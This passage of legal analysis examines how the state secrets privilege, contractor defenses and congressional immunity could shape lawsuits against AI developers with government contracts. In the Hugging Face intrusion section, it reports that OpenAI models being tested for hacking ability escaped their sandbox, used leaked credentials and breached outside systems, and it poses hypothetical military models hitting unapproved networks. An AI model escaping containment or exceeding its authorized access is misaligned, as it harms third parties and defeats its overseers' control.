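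Defendants cannot claim the privilege, but their defense can lead the government to claim it. Courthouse News' *State secrets privilege will quash suit with Saudi spymaster* describes a suit that accused Saudi Arabia's former intelligence chief of a $3.5 billion fraud. He argued that he could not defend himself without describing counterterrorism work with the United States, and the judge upheld the government's claim of privilege. The Wiley Rein newsletter notes that some companies may treat the prospect of dismissal as permission to deal harshly with others, and that some plaintiffs threaten to expose secrets to force a settlement.

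### How secrecy can hurt a contractor

In 1988 General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas, now part of Boeing, agreed to develop the A-12 stealth aircraft for the Navy at a fixed price of $4.8 billion. They fell almost two years behind, and in January 1991 the Navy canceled the contract and then demanded the return of about $1.35 billion. The companies argued that the government had contributed to the failure by not sharing what it knew about stealth from earlier aircraft. After witnesses revealed military secrets in two depositions, the Air Force warned against any further inquiry, and the trial court ended that line of inquiry.

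In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), the Supreme Court left both sides where they had been when the suit began. The Navy could not recover its $1.35 billion, and the companies, which had spent $3.88 billion and received $2.68 billion, could not recover the difference. The opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, suggests that contractors negotiate the timing and size of payments with this risk in mind. An AI developer in a dispute over a classified project would be better off if it had been paid early, because the court may leave the money with whichever side holds it.

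The privilege can also deprive a company of evidence it wants for its defense. Former detainees at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq sued CACI, a contractor that supplied interrogators. The Defense Department invoked the privilege three times to withhold evidence that CACI wanted, including the identities of interrogators. CACI asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not defend itself. The government took no position on dismissal, and the judge sent the case to trial with protective measures. In 2024 a jury awarded three former detainees $42 million. Bloomberg Law's *Iraq Torture Verdict Threatened by ‘Surprising’ Secrets Stance* (2025) quotes CACI's complaint that it had to defend itself "with both hands tied behind its back".

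An appeals court upheld the verdict in March 2026, according to Just Security. CACI had again argued that secrecy impaired its defense, Courthouse News reported. In August the same court threw out the verdict for a reason unrelated to secrecy. The Center for Constitutional Rights' *Following Radical Supreme Court Ruling, Appeals Court Strikes Down Historic Verdict* (2026) attributes the reversal to a June Supreme Court decision on the Alien Tort Statute, the 1789 law under which the men had sued. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* gives the same explanation.

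The CACI verdict therefore no longer stands, but the case is still a useful comparison with *Jeppesen*. Both suits accused a contractor of helping the government mistreat detainees. The government sought and won dismissal in *Jeppesen*, but in the CACI case it withheld evidence without seeking dismissal, and the contractor faced a jury. Two cases do not prove that the government's position decides the outcome, but they suggest that a developer should not count on the privilege to end a suit.

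### Recent decisions

The Supreme Court decided two state secrets cases in 2022, and the government won both. In *United States v. Zubaydah*, a Guantanamo detainee wanted testimony from two former CIA contractors about his treatment at an alleged secret prison in Poland. A former Polish president had acknowledged the site, but the US government had never confirmed it. The Court blocked the testimony and held that if these contractors confirmed the site, it would be "tantamount to a disclosure from the CIA itself". Justice Gorsuch dissented, arguing that ending the suit would not safeguard any secret.

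*Zubaydah* could matter a good deal for AI companies. OpenAI has engineers with security clearances working alongside military users. If one of them testified about an operation that newspapers had already described, the government could argue that the testimony amounted to official confirmation. A plaintiff could reply that the CIA contractors in that case had helped devise the interrogation program, whereas most engineers at a software supplier know much less.

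In *FBI v. Fazaga*, Muslims in Southern California alleged that the FBI had used an informant to spy on them because of their religion. A surveillance statute requires judges to review certain secret material in private, and the plaintiffs argued that this procedure replaced the privilege. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, but it did not decide when a successful claim of privilege requires dismissal.

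The Ninth Circuit later revived some of the claims, holding that the government had not shown that it would lose a valid defense or that the case could not continue safely. On April 6, 2026, the Supreme Court vacated that decision and sent the case back because the informant had recanted, according to Bloomberg Government's *US High Court Tosses Ninth Circuit Ruling in State-Secrets Case* (2026).

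The order left open whether a judge, before dismissing a suit, must examine the secret evidence and decide whether the defense would succeed. The government argues that this is unnecessary because privileged evidence should play no part in deciding who wins. If that view prevails, a defendant could win because of a secret defense that no judge had tested. In *Molerio v. FBI* (1984), by contrast, judges on the federal appeals court in Washington read the FBI's secret reason for rejecting a job applicant and satisfied themselves that it was lawful before they dismissed his claim.

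Another 2026 case involved software more directly. Law360's *Gov't Defeats IP Case By Invoking State Secrets Privilege* reports the dismissal of a suit over a patent and copyrighted material for object-based identification software. The case shows that an inventor can lose the chance to prove infringement when the government's use of the software is secret. The defendant was the federal government, so the case does not show that a software company can escape liability when the government invokes the privilege.

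### How often the government claims the privilege

Courts ruled on the privilege in fewer than 100 published civil cases between 1953 and early 2020, according to the Wiley Rein newsletter. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the attorney general approved use of the privilege in six acknowledged cases between 2009 and 2013. The Justice Department told Congress that it could not give a definitive total because some cases may be under seal.

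How often the privilege succeeds is harder to measure. In a court brief, the law professor Robert Chesney (2007) argued that the privilege frequently led to dismissal. When a judge refused to dismiss a suit over the no-fly list, the Federation of American Scientists' *Court Denies Motion to Dismiss State Secrets Case* first called the refusal apparently unprecedented, then added a correction that it had happened before. Elsea and Liu describe one such refusal in 2006, in a telephone surveillance suit against AT&T, before Congress granted the phone companies immunity.

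A count of dismissals would still leave out plaintiffs who settled or gave up. Counting upheld privilege claims instead would include cases that continued without the privileged evidence. It's also unclear how often the government invokes the privilege in purely private disputes. Crowell & Moring called the government's intervention in *Wever* "a rare move", while Elsea and Liu write that the government commonly intervenes in suits against contractors, especially military ones. Both could be right, since most companies never do classified work.

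### Which suits against an AI developer would need secrets

The privilege depends on the evidence in each case, so a developer could be almost immune from one suit and fully exposed to another. This is an inference from earlier cases, since the courts have not yet settled how the privilege applies to frontier AI.

| Suit | Evidence the plaintiff would need | Likely effect of the privilege |
|---|---|---|
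| A family sues over a consumer chatbot's advice | Transcripts, design decisions, the company's own safety tests | Little or none |
| An author sues over training data | Training records for a commercial model | Little or none |
| A victim sues after a criminal misuses a public model | The company's tests and warnings, perhaps government test results | Loss of any secret test results, but the suit probably continues |
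| A subcontractor sues over a classified project | Contract terms and details of the work | Possible dismissal |
| Someone sues over secret AI surveillance | Proof that an agency used the model on them | Probable dismissal |
| A soldier's family sues over a failed military system | Specifications, test results, how the unit used the system | Probable dismissal |

Suppose a model on a classified network identified a friendly vehicle as hostile, and a soldier died. The soldier's family would face nearly the same problem as the Stark families. They would have to prove what the system was supposed to do in those conditions, that the operators relied on it, and that the developer's carelessness caused the error. Published contract excerpts and benchmark scores would resemble the general performance evidence that failed in *Bareford*. The family would have a better chance if the failure happened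 on the Pentagon's unclassified chatbot portal, although the details of a military operation could still be secret.

The privilege is far less of an obstacle in a chatbot suit such as *Raine v. OpenAI*. The family can start with the chatbot conversation as evidence, whereas the plaintiff in *Zuckerbraun* could not establish what the ship's weapons were supposed to do. OpenAI's sales to the Pentagon do not make its consumer safety decisions secret.

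The government might have a better argument if the military used the same underlying model. In the Stark cases, the Navy secretary treated uncorrected weaknesses as secrets. Officials could similarly argue that the developer's files on how to defeat the consumer model's safeguards would help an enemy attack the military version. A judge might agree to withhold a few technical files for that reason. Dismissing the whole case would be much harder to justify, because millions of people can already probe the consumer model and the family could probably prove its claim without exact instructions for attacking it.

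A developer's defense could also depend on secret evidence. A company sued after a terrorist misused its model might answer that it had submitted the model to classified government testing and fixed the problems the testers found. If the government claimed privilege over the results, the company could ask for dismissal, arguing that it had lost a valid defense. The plaintiff would reply that favorable test results are only one piece of evidence about whether the company took reasonable care, and that the company's own tests are still available. The plaintiff's argument seems stronger, but the question the Supreme Court left open in *Fazaga* makes the result uncertain.

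The privilege can delay a case even if the claim eventually fails or officials decide not to make one. In *Wever*, the Justice Department asked the parties in September 2015 to postpone discovery while it considered what to protect, and it did not intervene until January 2017. The government acknowledged in its brief that it might have acted sooner. A family suing a developer with classified contracts could face a similar wait if officials asked to check the company's files first, even if they found nothing secret.

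## Defenses available to government contractors in injury lawsuits

Only the government can keep secrets out of a lawsuit, but a contractor can argue that it should not have to pay for an injury caused by a choice the government made. The Supreme Court decided three cases about this argument between February and April 2026. Contractors lost two and won the third, but that ruling only determines which court hears a case.

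### The helicopter hatch and the riverbank

The main defense for companies that sell equipment comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter crashed off the coast of Virginia during a training exercise, and its pilot drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch should have opened inward because water pressure can hold an outward-opening hatch shut. The government's contract required the hatch to open outward.

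The Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* (2026) reviews the reasoning in *Boyle*. The *Boyle* Court found that the federal government has a special interest in the liabilities that arise from its purchases, but that displacing state law also required a "significant conflict" between that interest and state law. It found one by drawing on the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the government for injuries but exempts officials' discretionary choices, such as the choice of a helicopter design. If a jury could make the manufacturer pay for that choice, manufacturers would refuse to build the design or raise their prices. Taxpayers would then bear the cost of a decision that Congress had protected from suit.

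This reasoning works only if the government really made the choice, so the manufacturer has to show three things:

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The manufacturer warned the government about any dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

Without the duty to warn, a manufacturer would have a reason to keep quiet, because it might lose the contract if it disclosed a danger.

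The defense generally does not cover a stock product that the government buys as is, or a defect that the specifications do not address. In *Boyle*, the Court gave the example of a contract that specifies an air conditioner's cooling capacity but not how to build the unit. If state law requires a safety feature, the manufacturer can comply with both the contract and state law, so state law still applies.

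Companies that perform work for the government can instead rely on *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction* (1940). The government hired a builder to redirect the Missouri River with dikes, and as expected, the river washed away almost 100 acres of the Yearsley family's land. The Supreme Court held that the builder was not liable because the government had the legal right to flood the land and had validly passed that authority to the builder, and the builder had done only what it was told.

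*Boyle* displaces state law on a product's design, and can apply even if the company drew up the design and the government only approved it. *Yearsley* protects a contractor's actions, and a company can raise it against both federal and state claims. But the government must have had the power to authorize and direct the action, and must have validly done so. A contractor that goes beyond its instructions loses the protection.

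GEO Group, which runs an immigration detention center in Aurora, Colorado, argued that *Yearsley* gave it more than a defense to liability. Detainees there had to clean the common areas without pay and faced up to 72 hours in solitary confinement if they didn't. They could also earn $1 a day for other work, such as cooking and laundry. When they sued, GEO said its government contract had authorized and directed these policies. The trial judge found nothing in the contract that told GEO to adopt them. GEO appealed before trial, claiming it shared the government's immunity and so had a right not to be tried.

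All nine justices ruled against GEO in February 2026, and the federal government sided with the detainees on the question. Justice Kagan's opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, explained that an immunity can protect even unlawful conduct, while *Yearsley* helps only a contractor that acted lawfully. *Yearsley* is therefore an ordinary defense, and a contractor that loses the argument before trial must wait until the case ends to appeal.

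The detainees sued in 2014, and GEO's appeal alone delayed their trial by more than three years. An AI developer whose *Yearsley* defense fails before trial now has to put its engineers on the witness stand and risk a verdict before a higher court considers the defense. That gives the plaintiff more leverage in settlement talks.

### Why suits from war zones used to fail

Neither *Boyle* nor *Yearsley* protects a contractor whose staff did something the military never ordered or approved. In 2009, however, the federal appeals court in Washington gave contractors in war zones a much broader defense in *Saleh v. Titan*. Iraqis who alleged abuse at Abu Ghraib and other prisons had sued Titan and CACI, which had supplied interpreters and interrogators to the US military, and the court ruled for both companies.

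The judges relied on a different exception in the Federal Tort Claims Act, which keeps the government immune from claims "arising out of the combatant activities of the military" in wartime. Although the exception covers only the government, the judges thought its purpose was to keep injury law off the battlefield, and that any state duty of care in combat would therefore conflict with federal policy.

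Under this rule, a suit failed if the contractor was part of combat activities that the military commanded. The contractor did not have to show that it had followed orders. The Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia, Maryland and the Carolinas, adopted the rule in 2014 in litigation over the burning of waste at military bases. Merrick Garland, then a judge on the Washington court, had dissented in *Saleh*, arguing that the contract resembled the one for the air conditioner because the government had not required or authorized the conduct at issue.

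### The Bagram bombing

On Veterans Day in 2016, Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old Army specialist, confronted Ahmad Nayeb, who was walking toward a race at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. Nayeb detonated a suicide vest, killing five people, wounding 17, and leaving Hencely permanently disabled.

Nayeb worked on the base for a subcontractor of Fluor, a military contractor. The military had approved him for the job even though it knew about his past involvement with the Taliban. Military rules required Fluor to escort him everywhere except his work site and to keep him in constant view. Army investigators found that Fluor had let him go undetected for nearly an hour on the day of the attack. Fluor had also let him check out tools he did not need for his job, which he used to make the bomb.

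Hencely sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law, and the Fourth Circuit blocked the suit under its version of the *Saleh* rule. On April 22, 2026, the Supreme Court reversed, 6–3. Justice Thomas wrote that *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government directed the conduct the plaintiff is suing over. The military had told Fluor to hire Afghans, but according to Hencely it had not told Fluor to leave Nayeb unsupervised, so Fluor could have obeyed both the Army and state law.

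Fluor also argued that the Constitution blocks such suits by giving the federal government the power to wage war. Thomas replied that courts had awarded damages over wartime conduct since 1804, when a Navy captain had to pay for seizing a Danish ship. During the Second World War, a dairy that supplied an Army camp still had to follow Pennsylvania's milk price rules. Unless a federal statute provides otherwise, states can regulate federal contractors on the same terms as other companies. Selling to the Pentagon therefore does not by itself exempt an AI developer from state law.

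In 2008 the Defense Department warned contractors not to expect to "avoid accountability to third parties for their own actions" by claiming the government's sovereign protection.

The law firm Morrison Foerster says the change replaces a blanket rule with an inquiry into the specific conduct. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) predicts that defense contractors will reconsider their contract prices. Contractors in combat can still defend themselves by showing that a suit actually challenges a military decision. Fluor may still win, because the justices only assumed that it had violated its instructions and sent the case back without deciding whether it was liable.

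The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court's decision also overrides similar rules in other appeals courts, including the one in Washington. The report suggests that Congress could leave the matter to judges, pass a law that blocks such suits, or make clear that the combat exception does not protect contractors.

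### The dissent's warning about military decisions and secrets

Justice Alito, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh, would have blocked Hencely's suit on constitutional grounds, without relying on *Boyle* or the *Saleh* rule. The Constitution gives Congress and the president the power to wage war and denies it to the states. Alito argued that state injury law intrudes on this power when it leads a jury to judge how commanders balanced risks on a base under attack.

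The hiring program reflected one such balance. Commanders gave Nayeb access to the base despite the obvious danger because they wanted to support the Afghan economy and draw former Taliban members away from the insurgency.

Although Hencely sued only Fluor, Alito expected the trial to put the military's decision before the jury. Fluor had said it would blame the military, a tactic known as pointing to the "empty chair" because the party blamed is not in the courtroom. Fluor had a strong motive to do so because the military is immune, and under South Carolina law Fluor might have to pay all of Hencely's compensatory damages even if the military was partly at fault.

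Alito also worried that in discovery either side might demand sensitive documents about threats to the base and the compromises behind its security policy. The government might be able to resist only by invoking the state secrets privilege, and it had not ruled that out. Commanders could face cross-examination when they had urgent work elsewhere, and suits by serving soldiers could weaken discipline. Contractors near combat would have to weigh military orders against what a jury might decide years later. The court might even have to apply Afghan law as it stood in 2016, because South Carolina courts usually apply the law of the place where an injury happened.

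The majority answered some of these concerns well. The Fourth Circuit had concluded that the claims would not require a court to judge military decisions, and both sides had relied on South Carolina law. But the majority said little about discovery, where Alito's concern is realistic. A developer sued over a military AI system would have good reason to demand the operators' logs, the military's test results, and messages about how much risk commanders had accepted, some of which would be classified. Still, a judge can exclude particular documents without ending the suit. Alito's approach would have ended Hencely's suit before anyone knew whether secret information was needed to decide it.

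### What happened to the Abu Ghraib verdict

The $42 million verdict against CACI came in a separate suit, *Al Shimari v. CACI*. After years of appeals, only claims under the Alien Tort Statute remained at trial. The jury awarded each of the three men $3 million in compensatory damages and $11 million in punitive damages, according to Just Security.

In March 2026, the Fourth Circuit upheld the verdict by two votes to one and rejected CACI's claim to share the government's immunity. According to an analysis published by the legal directory Chambers, the decision requires a contractor to prove that the government specifically authorized its conduct. The Supreme Court set a similar requirement in *Hencely* six weeks later.

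The same court threw out the verdict in August, after the Supreme Court narrowed the statute in *Cisco Systems v. Doe*. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Al Shimari, et al. v. CACI* reports that the judges ordered the case dismissed, rejecting the men's argument that their claims fit a remaining exception for violations comparable to piracy. CACI did not win by showing that the military had ordered the abuse. The March ruling on authorization no longer binds other courts, although *Hencely* supports much the same approach.

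The statute covers only suits by foreigners, so narrowing it does not affect an American family suing an AI developer. A foreign civilian injured by a military AI system would have more difficulty and would probably have to sue under state or foreign law, where *Hencely* removes one obstacle but leaves others, such as secrecy and filing deadlines.

### Moving a case to federal court

The decision that contractors won arose from a dispute over damage to Louisiana's coastal marshes. In 2013 several parishes, the state's equivalent of counties, filed 42 suits in state court against oil and gas companies. Some of the claims dated back to the Second World War. An expert for the parishes said that Chevron should have used steel tanks instead of earthen pits and built roads instead of canals.

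Chevron asked to move its case to federal court. Federal law allows this when a suit is "for or relating to" actions that someone took under a federal officer's authority. The company's wartime predecessor had refined aviation fuel for the military, partly from its own Louisiana oil. The Supreme Court's *Chevron USA Inc. et al. v. Plaquemines Parish, Louisiana, et al* (2026) sets out the requirements for a private company:

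- It acted under a federal officer, as some contractors do.
- The suit is for or relates to actions it took in that role.
- It has a colorable federal defense, meaning one plausible enough for a court to consider.

The lower court had sent the case back because the fuel contract did not say how Chevron should obtain its oil. The Supreme Court disagreed on April 17, holding that the government did not have to order or even mention the drilling methods, as long as they were closely connected to the work it had hired Chevron to do. The Court found that connection because more oil meant more fuel and the pits saved steel that the government wanted to conserve. Justice Jackson agreed with the result but would have required the federal work to be a cause of the conduct in the suit.

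The connection can't be too remote. The Court gave the example of a suit that accused an oil company of misleading consumers about climate change. An appeals court had refused to connect the company's advertising with fuel it had produced for the government decades earlier.

A claim survives removal, and a federal judge would normally apply the same state injury law to it. But a company may prefer a federal judge, or a jury drawn from a wider area than the county it allegedly harmed. Disputes over removal can also take a long time. Most orders that send a case back to state court cannot be appealed, but Congress made an exception for federal officer cases. The parishes sued in 2013, and in 2026 the courts were still deciding whether Chevron's case should be heard in state or federal court.

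Justice Thomas wrote both the *Chevron* and *Hencely* opinions, which were issued five days apart. Under the two decisions, a contract's silence about the conduct in a suit usually defeats a *Boyle* or *Yearsley* defense but does not necessarily prevent removal to federal court. A developer might therefore succeed in moving a suit to federal court but still fail to establish either defense.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

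On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but it didn't know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were behind the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but its chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

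OpenAI had been testing internally how well its models could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* reports that the models escaped their isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a tool for storing software packages. They also used login credentials they had found exposed online to enter four accounts on other services. OpenAI counted about 17,600 actions by the models during the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says its staff used other AI agents to reconstruct what had happened.

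The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in a California state court on September 29. It alleges that OpenAI broke the state's computer crime law by, among other things, disabling its agents' cyber guardrails and giving them tasks they could not solve as intended. The nonprofit is asking for an injunction against further unauthorized access (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, not the nonprofit, but the nonprofit says that responding to the incident diverted its work and resources. OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

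The complaint also relies on a California law that took effect in January 2026. The law prevents a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). But a state law cannot take away a federal defense, so if the government had told a developer to do what caused the harm, the developer could still use that as a defense.

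### The same intrusion with more government involvement

Suppose a model breaks into an outside company's systems, and the company sues the developer in California state court for failing to contain the model and violating the computer crime law. The developer's defenses depend on what the government asked it to do.

| Setting | *Boyle* | *Yearsley* | Removal to federal court |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own internal test | Fails | Fails | Unlikely |
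| A government evaluation of the same model | Probably fails | Fails unless the government directed the action that caused the harm | Plausible |
| A model built to a military specification | May cover features the military specified | May cover actions the military lawfully ordered | Likely |

When a developer runs its own internal test, as OpenAI says it did in July, the developer chooses the task, sets up the test environment and decides which safeguards to turn off. The *Boyle* defense fails because the government supplied no specification, and the *Yearsley* defense fails because the government gave no instruction. A Pentagon contract for other work makes no difference to either defense.

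The developer might still try to use *Chevron* to get the case into federal court. Chevron's oil went into military fuel, and the developer could argue that its cyber tests similarly help it build military models. That argument would be stronger if the tested model was about to go to the Pentagon and the contract called for cyber capabilities. But the developer would also need a plausible federal defense, and it is hard to see what that would be when no official had any part in the test. A general claim that its research serves national security would not be enough.

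Suppose that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing center, asks the developer for a version of the same model with reduced safeguards. Its evaluators tell the model to attack a practice network hosted by the developer. The model escapes through a flaw in the developer's software and breaks into another company's systems.

The developer would correctly say that the government asked for a dangerous model and told the model to attack, but the company is suing over the model's escape. The evaluators asked for fewer refusals and did not ask for weak containment. Fluor was in a similar position because the military told it to hire Afghans but did not tell it to leave them unsupervised. The developer would also have trouble relying on *Boyle* because the testing center does not buy the model.

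The *Yearsley* defense would be stronger if the evaluators had designed the test environment and ordered the developer to connect it to the internet over the developer's objections, because the harm would then come from following an instruction. A court would still have to ask whether the evaluators could validly authorize that harm. In *Yearsley* the government had the right to flood the land, and everyone expected the flooding. A testing center has no obvious right to break into a private company's computers, and permission to attack a practice network does not extend to real ones.

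Removal has a better chance. The suit would clearly relate to the evaluation, and the *Yearsley* argument might be plausible enough to support removal even if it later failed. The main dispute would be whether the developer was acting under a federal officer. In *Watson v. Philip Morris* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a cigarette maker was not doing so merely because it complied with detailed federal rules on testing and advertising. An AI developer could answer that it was helping the government with its own security research, and the plaintiff would reply that the developer had volunteered its own product for inspection. Either side could win, but an agreement that gave the developer specific tasks would help its case.

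**A model built to a military specification.** Suppose instead that the military orders a model for offensive cyber operations. The contract requires the model to carry out attack commands from authorized users without asking for confirmation and to stay within a list of approved networks. During an exercise, the model breaks into a company network that is not on the list.

If the company argues that the model should have asked for confirmation, the developer's *Boyle* defense may succeed. The military specified that the model act without confirmation, so the developer could not have added that step without breaking the contract. The developer would still have to show that it had warned the military about the dangers it knew of. If its models had already escaped from one of its own tests, it would need to have disclosed this unless the military already knew.

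The company has a much stronger argument if it claims that the model should have stayed within the list of approved networks. The specification required the same thing, so the developer can't blame the specification, and the intrusion is evidence that the model did not conform to it. If the contract had not addressed approved networks, the defense would still fail, because the government would not have made any choice about containment. The defense would protect a developer from liability for a failure like this only if the military had knowingly approved the specific weakness that caused it.

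*Yearsley* would apply if the military had told the developer's engineers to attack that particular company and had the legal authority to give that order. An order to run the exercise would not cover a mistake about the target. The developer could probably move the case to federal court, where the government might claim the state secrets privilege, which could end the suit even if both contractor defenses failed.

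### Whether a specification can be precise about a trained model

The *Boyle* test assumes that someone can specify a product and check whether it conforms. An engineer can draw which way a hatch should open and then check the finished hatch. AI developers instead train a model on a very large amount of data, and no one can tell from the trained model how it will behave in every situation. How a court would apply "reasonably precise specifications" to such a product is unsettled, but the contract could try to be precise in several ways.

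The military could specify results. Suppose a contract allows the model to refuse no more than 1 percent of lawful commands on a test of 10,000, or 100. The model refuses 60 and passes. It later carries out a command that shuts down a hospital's network, and a patient's family argues that it should have refused. The contract sets a precise limit on refusals but has no requirement about hospitals. The developer could have trained the model to refuse that command and still met the limit, much as the air conditioner's manufacturer could add a safety feature without reducing its cooling capacity. A court would probably find no conflict between the contract and state law.

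The developer might reply that it cannot control each refusal individually, and that lowering the overall rate inevitably removes some good ones. If it could prove this, and had warned the military, its defense would be stronger. But the defense would also require that the military had set a limit on refusals so low that no safer model could meet it. The phrase "minimal refusal rates", which appears in the disputed version of OpenAI's Pentagon contract, falls far short of such a limit.

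A contract that specifies how to build the model would help the developer more. The military could require the developer to remove a particular filter, leave certain safety examples out of the training data, or use exact instructions for the model's behavior. Each requirement is precise, and the developer's records could show whether it complied. If the missing filter caused the injury, the government chose the feature that the plaintiff is complaining about. The defense still wouldn't cover unexpected behavior produced by the developer's other training choices.

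The military could also test a finished model and approve it. This could help the developer, because *Boyle* lets the government approve a design that the company drew up. But in *Trevino v. General Dynamics* (1989), a case about the deaths of Navy divers in a submarine's diving chamber, the Fifth Circuit held that the government must actually evaluate the design, not just rubber-stamp it. The developer would have a good argument if military testers found a specific weakness and accepted it in writing. If they ran only general benchmarks and never saw the behavior that later hurt someone, it would be hard to say that the military had chosen that behavior.

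Frequent updates also make military approval less useful as a defense. A helicopter hatch stays as the Navy approved it until someone replaces it, but developers often retrain models or change their safety filters. The developer would have to show that the version involved in the accident was the one the military had approved, or that the changes were unrelated to the injury. That would require keeping old versions and test records, which a plaintiff could ask to see.

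## Immunity granted by Congress, from telephone surveillance to cyber threat sharing

A contractor that relies on *Boyle* or *Yearsley* has to prove that the government made the choice that caused the injury. Congress can remove that burden by passing a law that ends the lawsuit. It did so in 2008 for telephone companies accused of helping the National Security Agency (NSA) spy on their customers, two years after a judge refused to dismiss one of the suits.

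### The suits against AT&T and other carriers

Soon after September 11, 2001, President Bush authorized the NSA to intercept international communications by people it linked to al-Qaeda. The agency did not get warrants, although federal law generally requires a court order for surveillance that picks up someone in the United States. The New York Times revealed the program in December 2005. *Retroactive Immunity Provided by the FISA Amendments Act of 2008* (Liu, 2008) reports that the administration argued the program was lawful under the Constitution and Congress's 2001 authorization of military force. In January 2007 the administration agreed to seek approval from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears such requests in secret.

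Customers began suing the carriers in 2006. In *Hepting v. AT&T*, a class action in San Francisco, customers accused AT&T of giving the NSA direct access to nearly all the communications that passed through its US facilities. Unlike most people who suspect secret surveillance, they had documents, including three obtained by Mark Klein, a former AT&T technician. They said these showed how the company had set up the access at a San Francisco site.

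The government intervened and claimed the state secrets privilege. AT&T also asked for dismissal, arguing that it was immune and that the customers had failed to allege that it lacked a government certification. The right certification would have made its help legal under the wiretap laws.

The trial judge in *Hepting v. AT & T Corp* (Walker, 2006) read the classified filings in private and denied both requests. He reasoned that public statements by the government and AT&T meant the program's existence was no longer a secret. The privilege might still block particular evidence later, and he left open whether that would end the case. JURIST's *Judge rejects DOJ bid to dismiss NSA wiretapping suit against telecom giant* (2006) quotes him as saying that dismissing the case at the outset "would sacrifice liberty for no apparent enhancement of security".

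Days later a federal judge in Chicago dismissed a suit that accused AT&T of handing over customers' calling records. Officials had never confirmed or denied collecting such records, so the judge considered the matter still secret. The defendant was the same as in the earlier case, and the outcome depended largely on what the government had chosen to admit.

### How section 802 works

AT&T and the government appealed the *Hepting* ruling, but Congress acted before the appeals court decided. Section 802, part of the U.S. Congress's *Public Law 110–261* (2008), tells courts to dismiss a suit against a company for helping an intelligence agency if the attorney general certifies any one of these facts:

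1. The surveillance court ordered the help.
2. The company had a written certification under the wiretap law or the law on national security letters, which are demands for customer records.
3. The government had issued a directive under certain surveillance statutes.
4. The help was part of a counterterrorism program that the president authorized between September 11, 2001 and January 17, 2007, and officials had told the company in writing that the program was authorized and "determined to be lawful".
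5. The company did not provide the help.

Congress wrote the fourth ground for immunity to cover the pending suits. It requires only that officials had assured the company in writing that the program was lawful, whether or not it was.

The judge must accept the certification if "substantial evidence" supports it. Liu explains that this means more than a scintilla of evidence, and that judges must dismiss the suit if they think a reasonable person could believe the certified facts. Customers may submit documents and argue points of law, but they can't see classified material. In Liu's reading, a judge might even be able to dismiss a case after looking only at what the attorney general supplied.

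If the attorney general declares that disclosure would harm national security, the judge reviews the material in private. The public order may state whether the case is dismissed and what legal standards applied, but it may not reveal which ground the attorney general used. A customer who loses therefore can't tell whether the company helped the NSA relying on an official assurance or never helped at all.

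Section 803 also bars states from investigating a carrier's alleged help to an intelligence agency, demanding information about it, or penalizing the carrier for it. Section 804 requires the attorney general to report certifications to congressional committees twice a year.

No one can compel the attorney general to issue a certification, so the executive branch controls the immunity, as it does the state secrets privilege. A company that had fallen out with the administration could not rely on it.

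The Senate considered three amendments that would have made the immunity harder to get, and adopted none. Senator Specter's would have let a suit proceed if the judge found the underlying program unconstitutional. Senator Whitehouse's would have required the attorney general to also certify that the company had reasonably and in good faith believed its conduct was legal. Senator Bingaman's would have paused the suits until inspectors general had investigated the program and reported to Congress.

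Attorney General Michael Mukasey soon filed a public certification and a classified one. He confirmed in the public one that the program existed but denied the alleged dragnet. The judge who had let *Hepting* go forward applied the new law and dismissed the claims against the carriers in *In Re National Security Agency Telecommunications Records Litigation* (Walker, 2009).

Thirty-three suits reached the Ninth Circuit, which upheld section 802 on December 29, 2011, in an opinion that FindLaw reproduces. The court rejected the customers' arguments that Congress had given the attorney general a power that belongs to legislators and judges, and had denied them a fair hearing. It held that the law violated neither the separation of powers nor due process, because Congress had set the conditions for dismissal itself and a judge still reviewed the evidence, as Justia's *Hepting, et al. v. AT&T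 Corp., et al* (2011) summarizes. A separate group argued that the government had taken their property without compensation when it ended their claims. They lost the same day because they had sued in a court without jurisdiction over the question. The Supreme Court declined to hear *Hepting* in 2012.

### Whether customers could sue the government instead

Section 802 protects companies but leaves claims against the government intact, so supporters could say that Congress had only redirected the lawsuits toward the party most responsible. *Jewel v. NSA* tested that argument. Carolyn Jewel, also a *Hepting* plaintiff, and several other AT&T customers sued the NSA and senior officials in September 2008.

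In January 2010 the trial judge dismissed the case because the customers had not shown that the surveillance affected them personally, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Jewel v. National Security Agency*. The Ninth Circuit revived the case on the same day it upheld the companies' immunity. A new trial judge rejected part of the case in 2015, partly on state secrets grounds. The customers appealed, and in *Jewel v. National Security Agency* (McKeown, 2015) the Ninth Circuit sent the case back because the appeal was premature.

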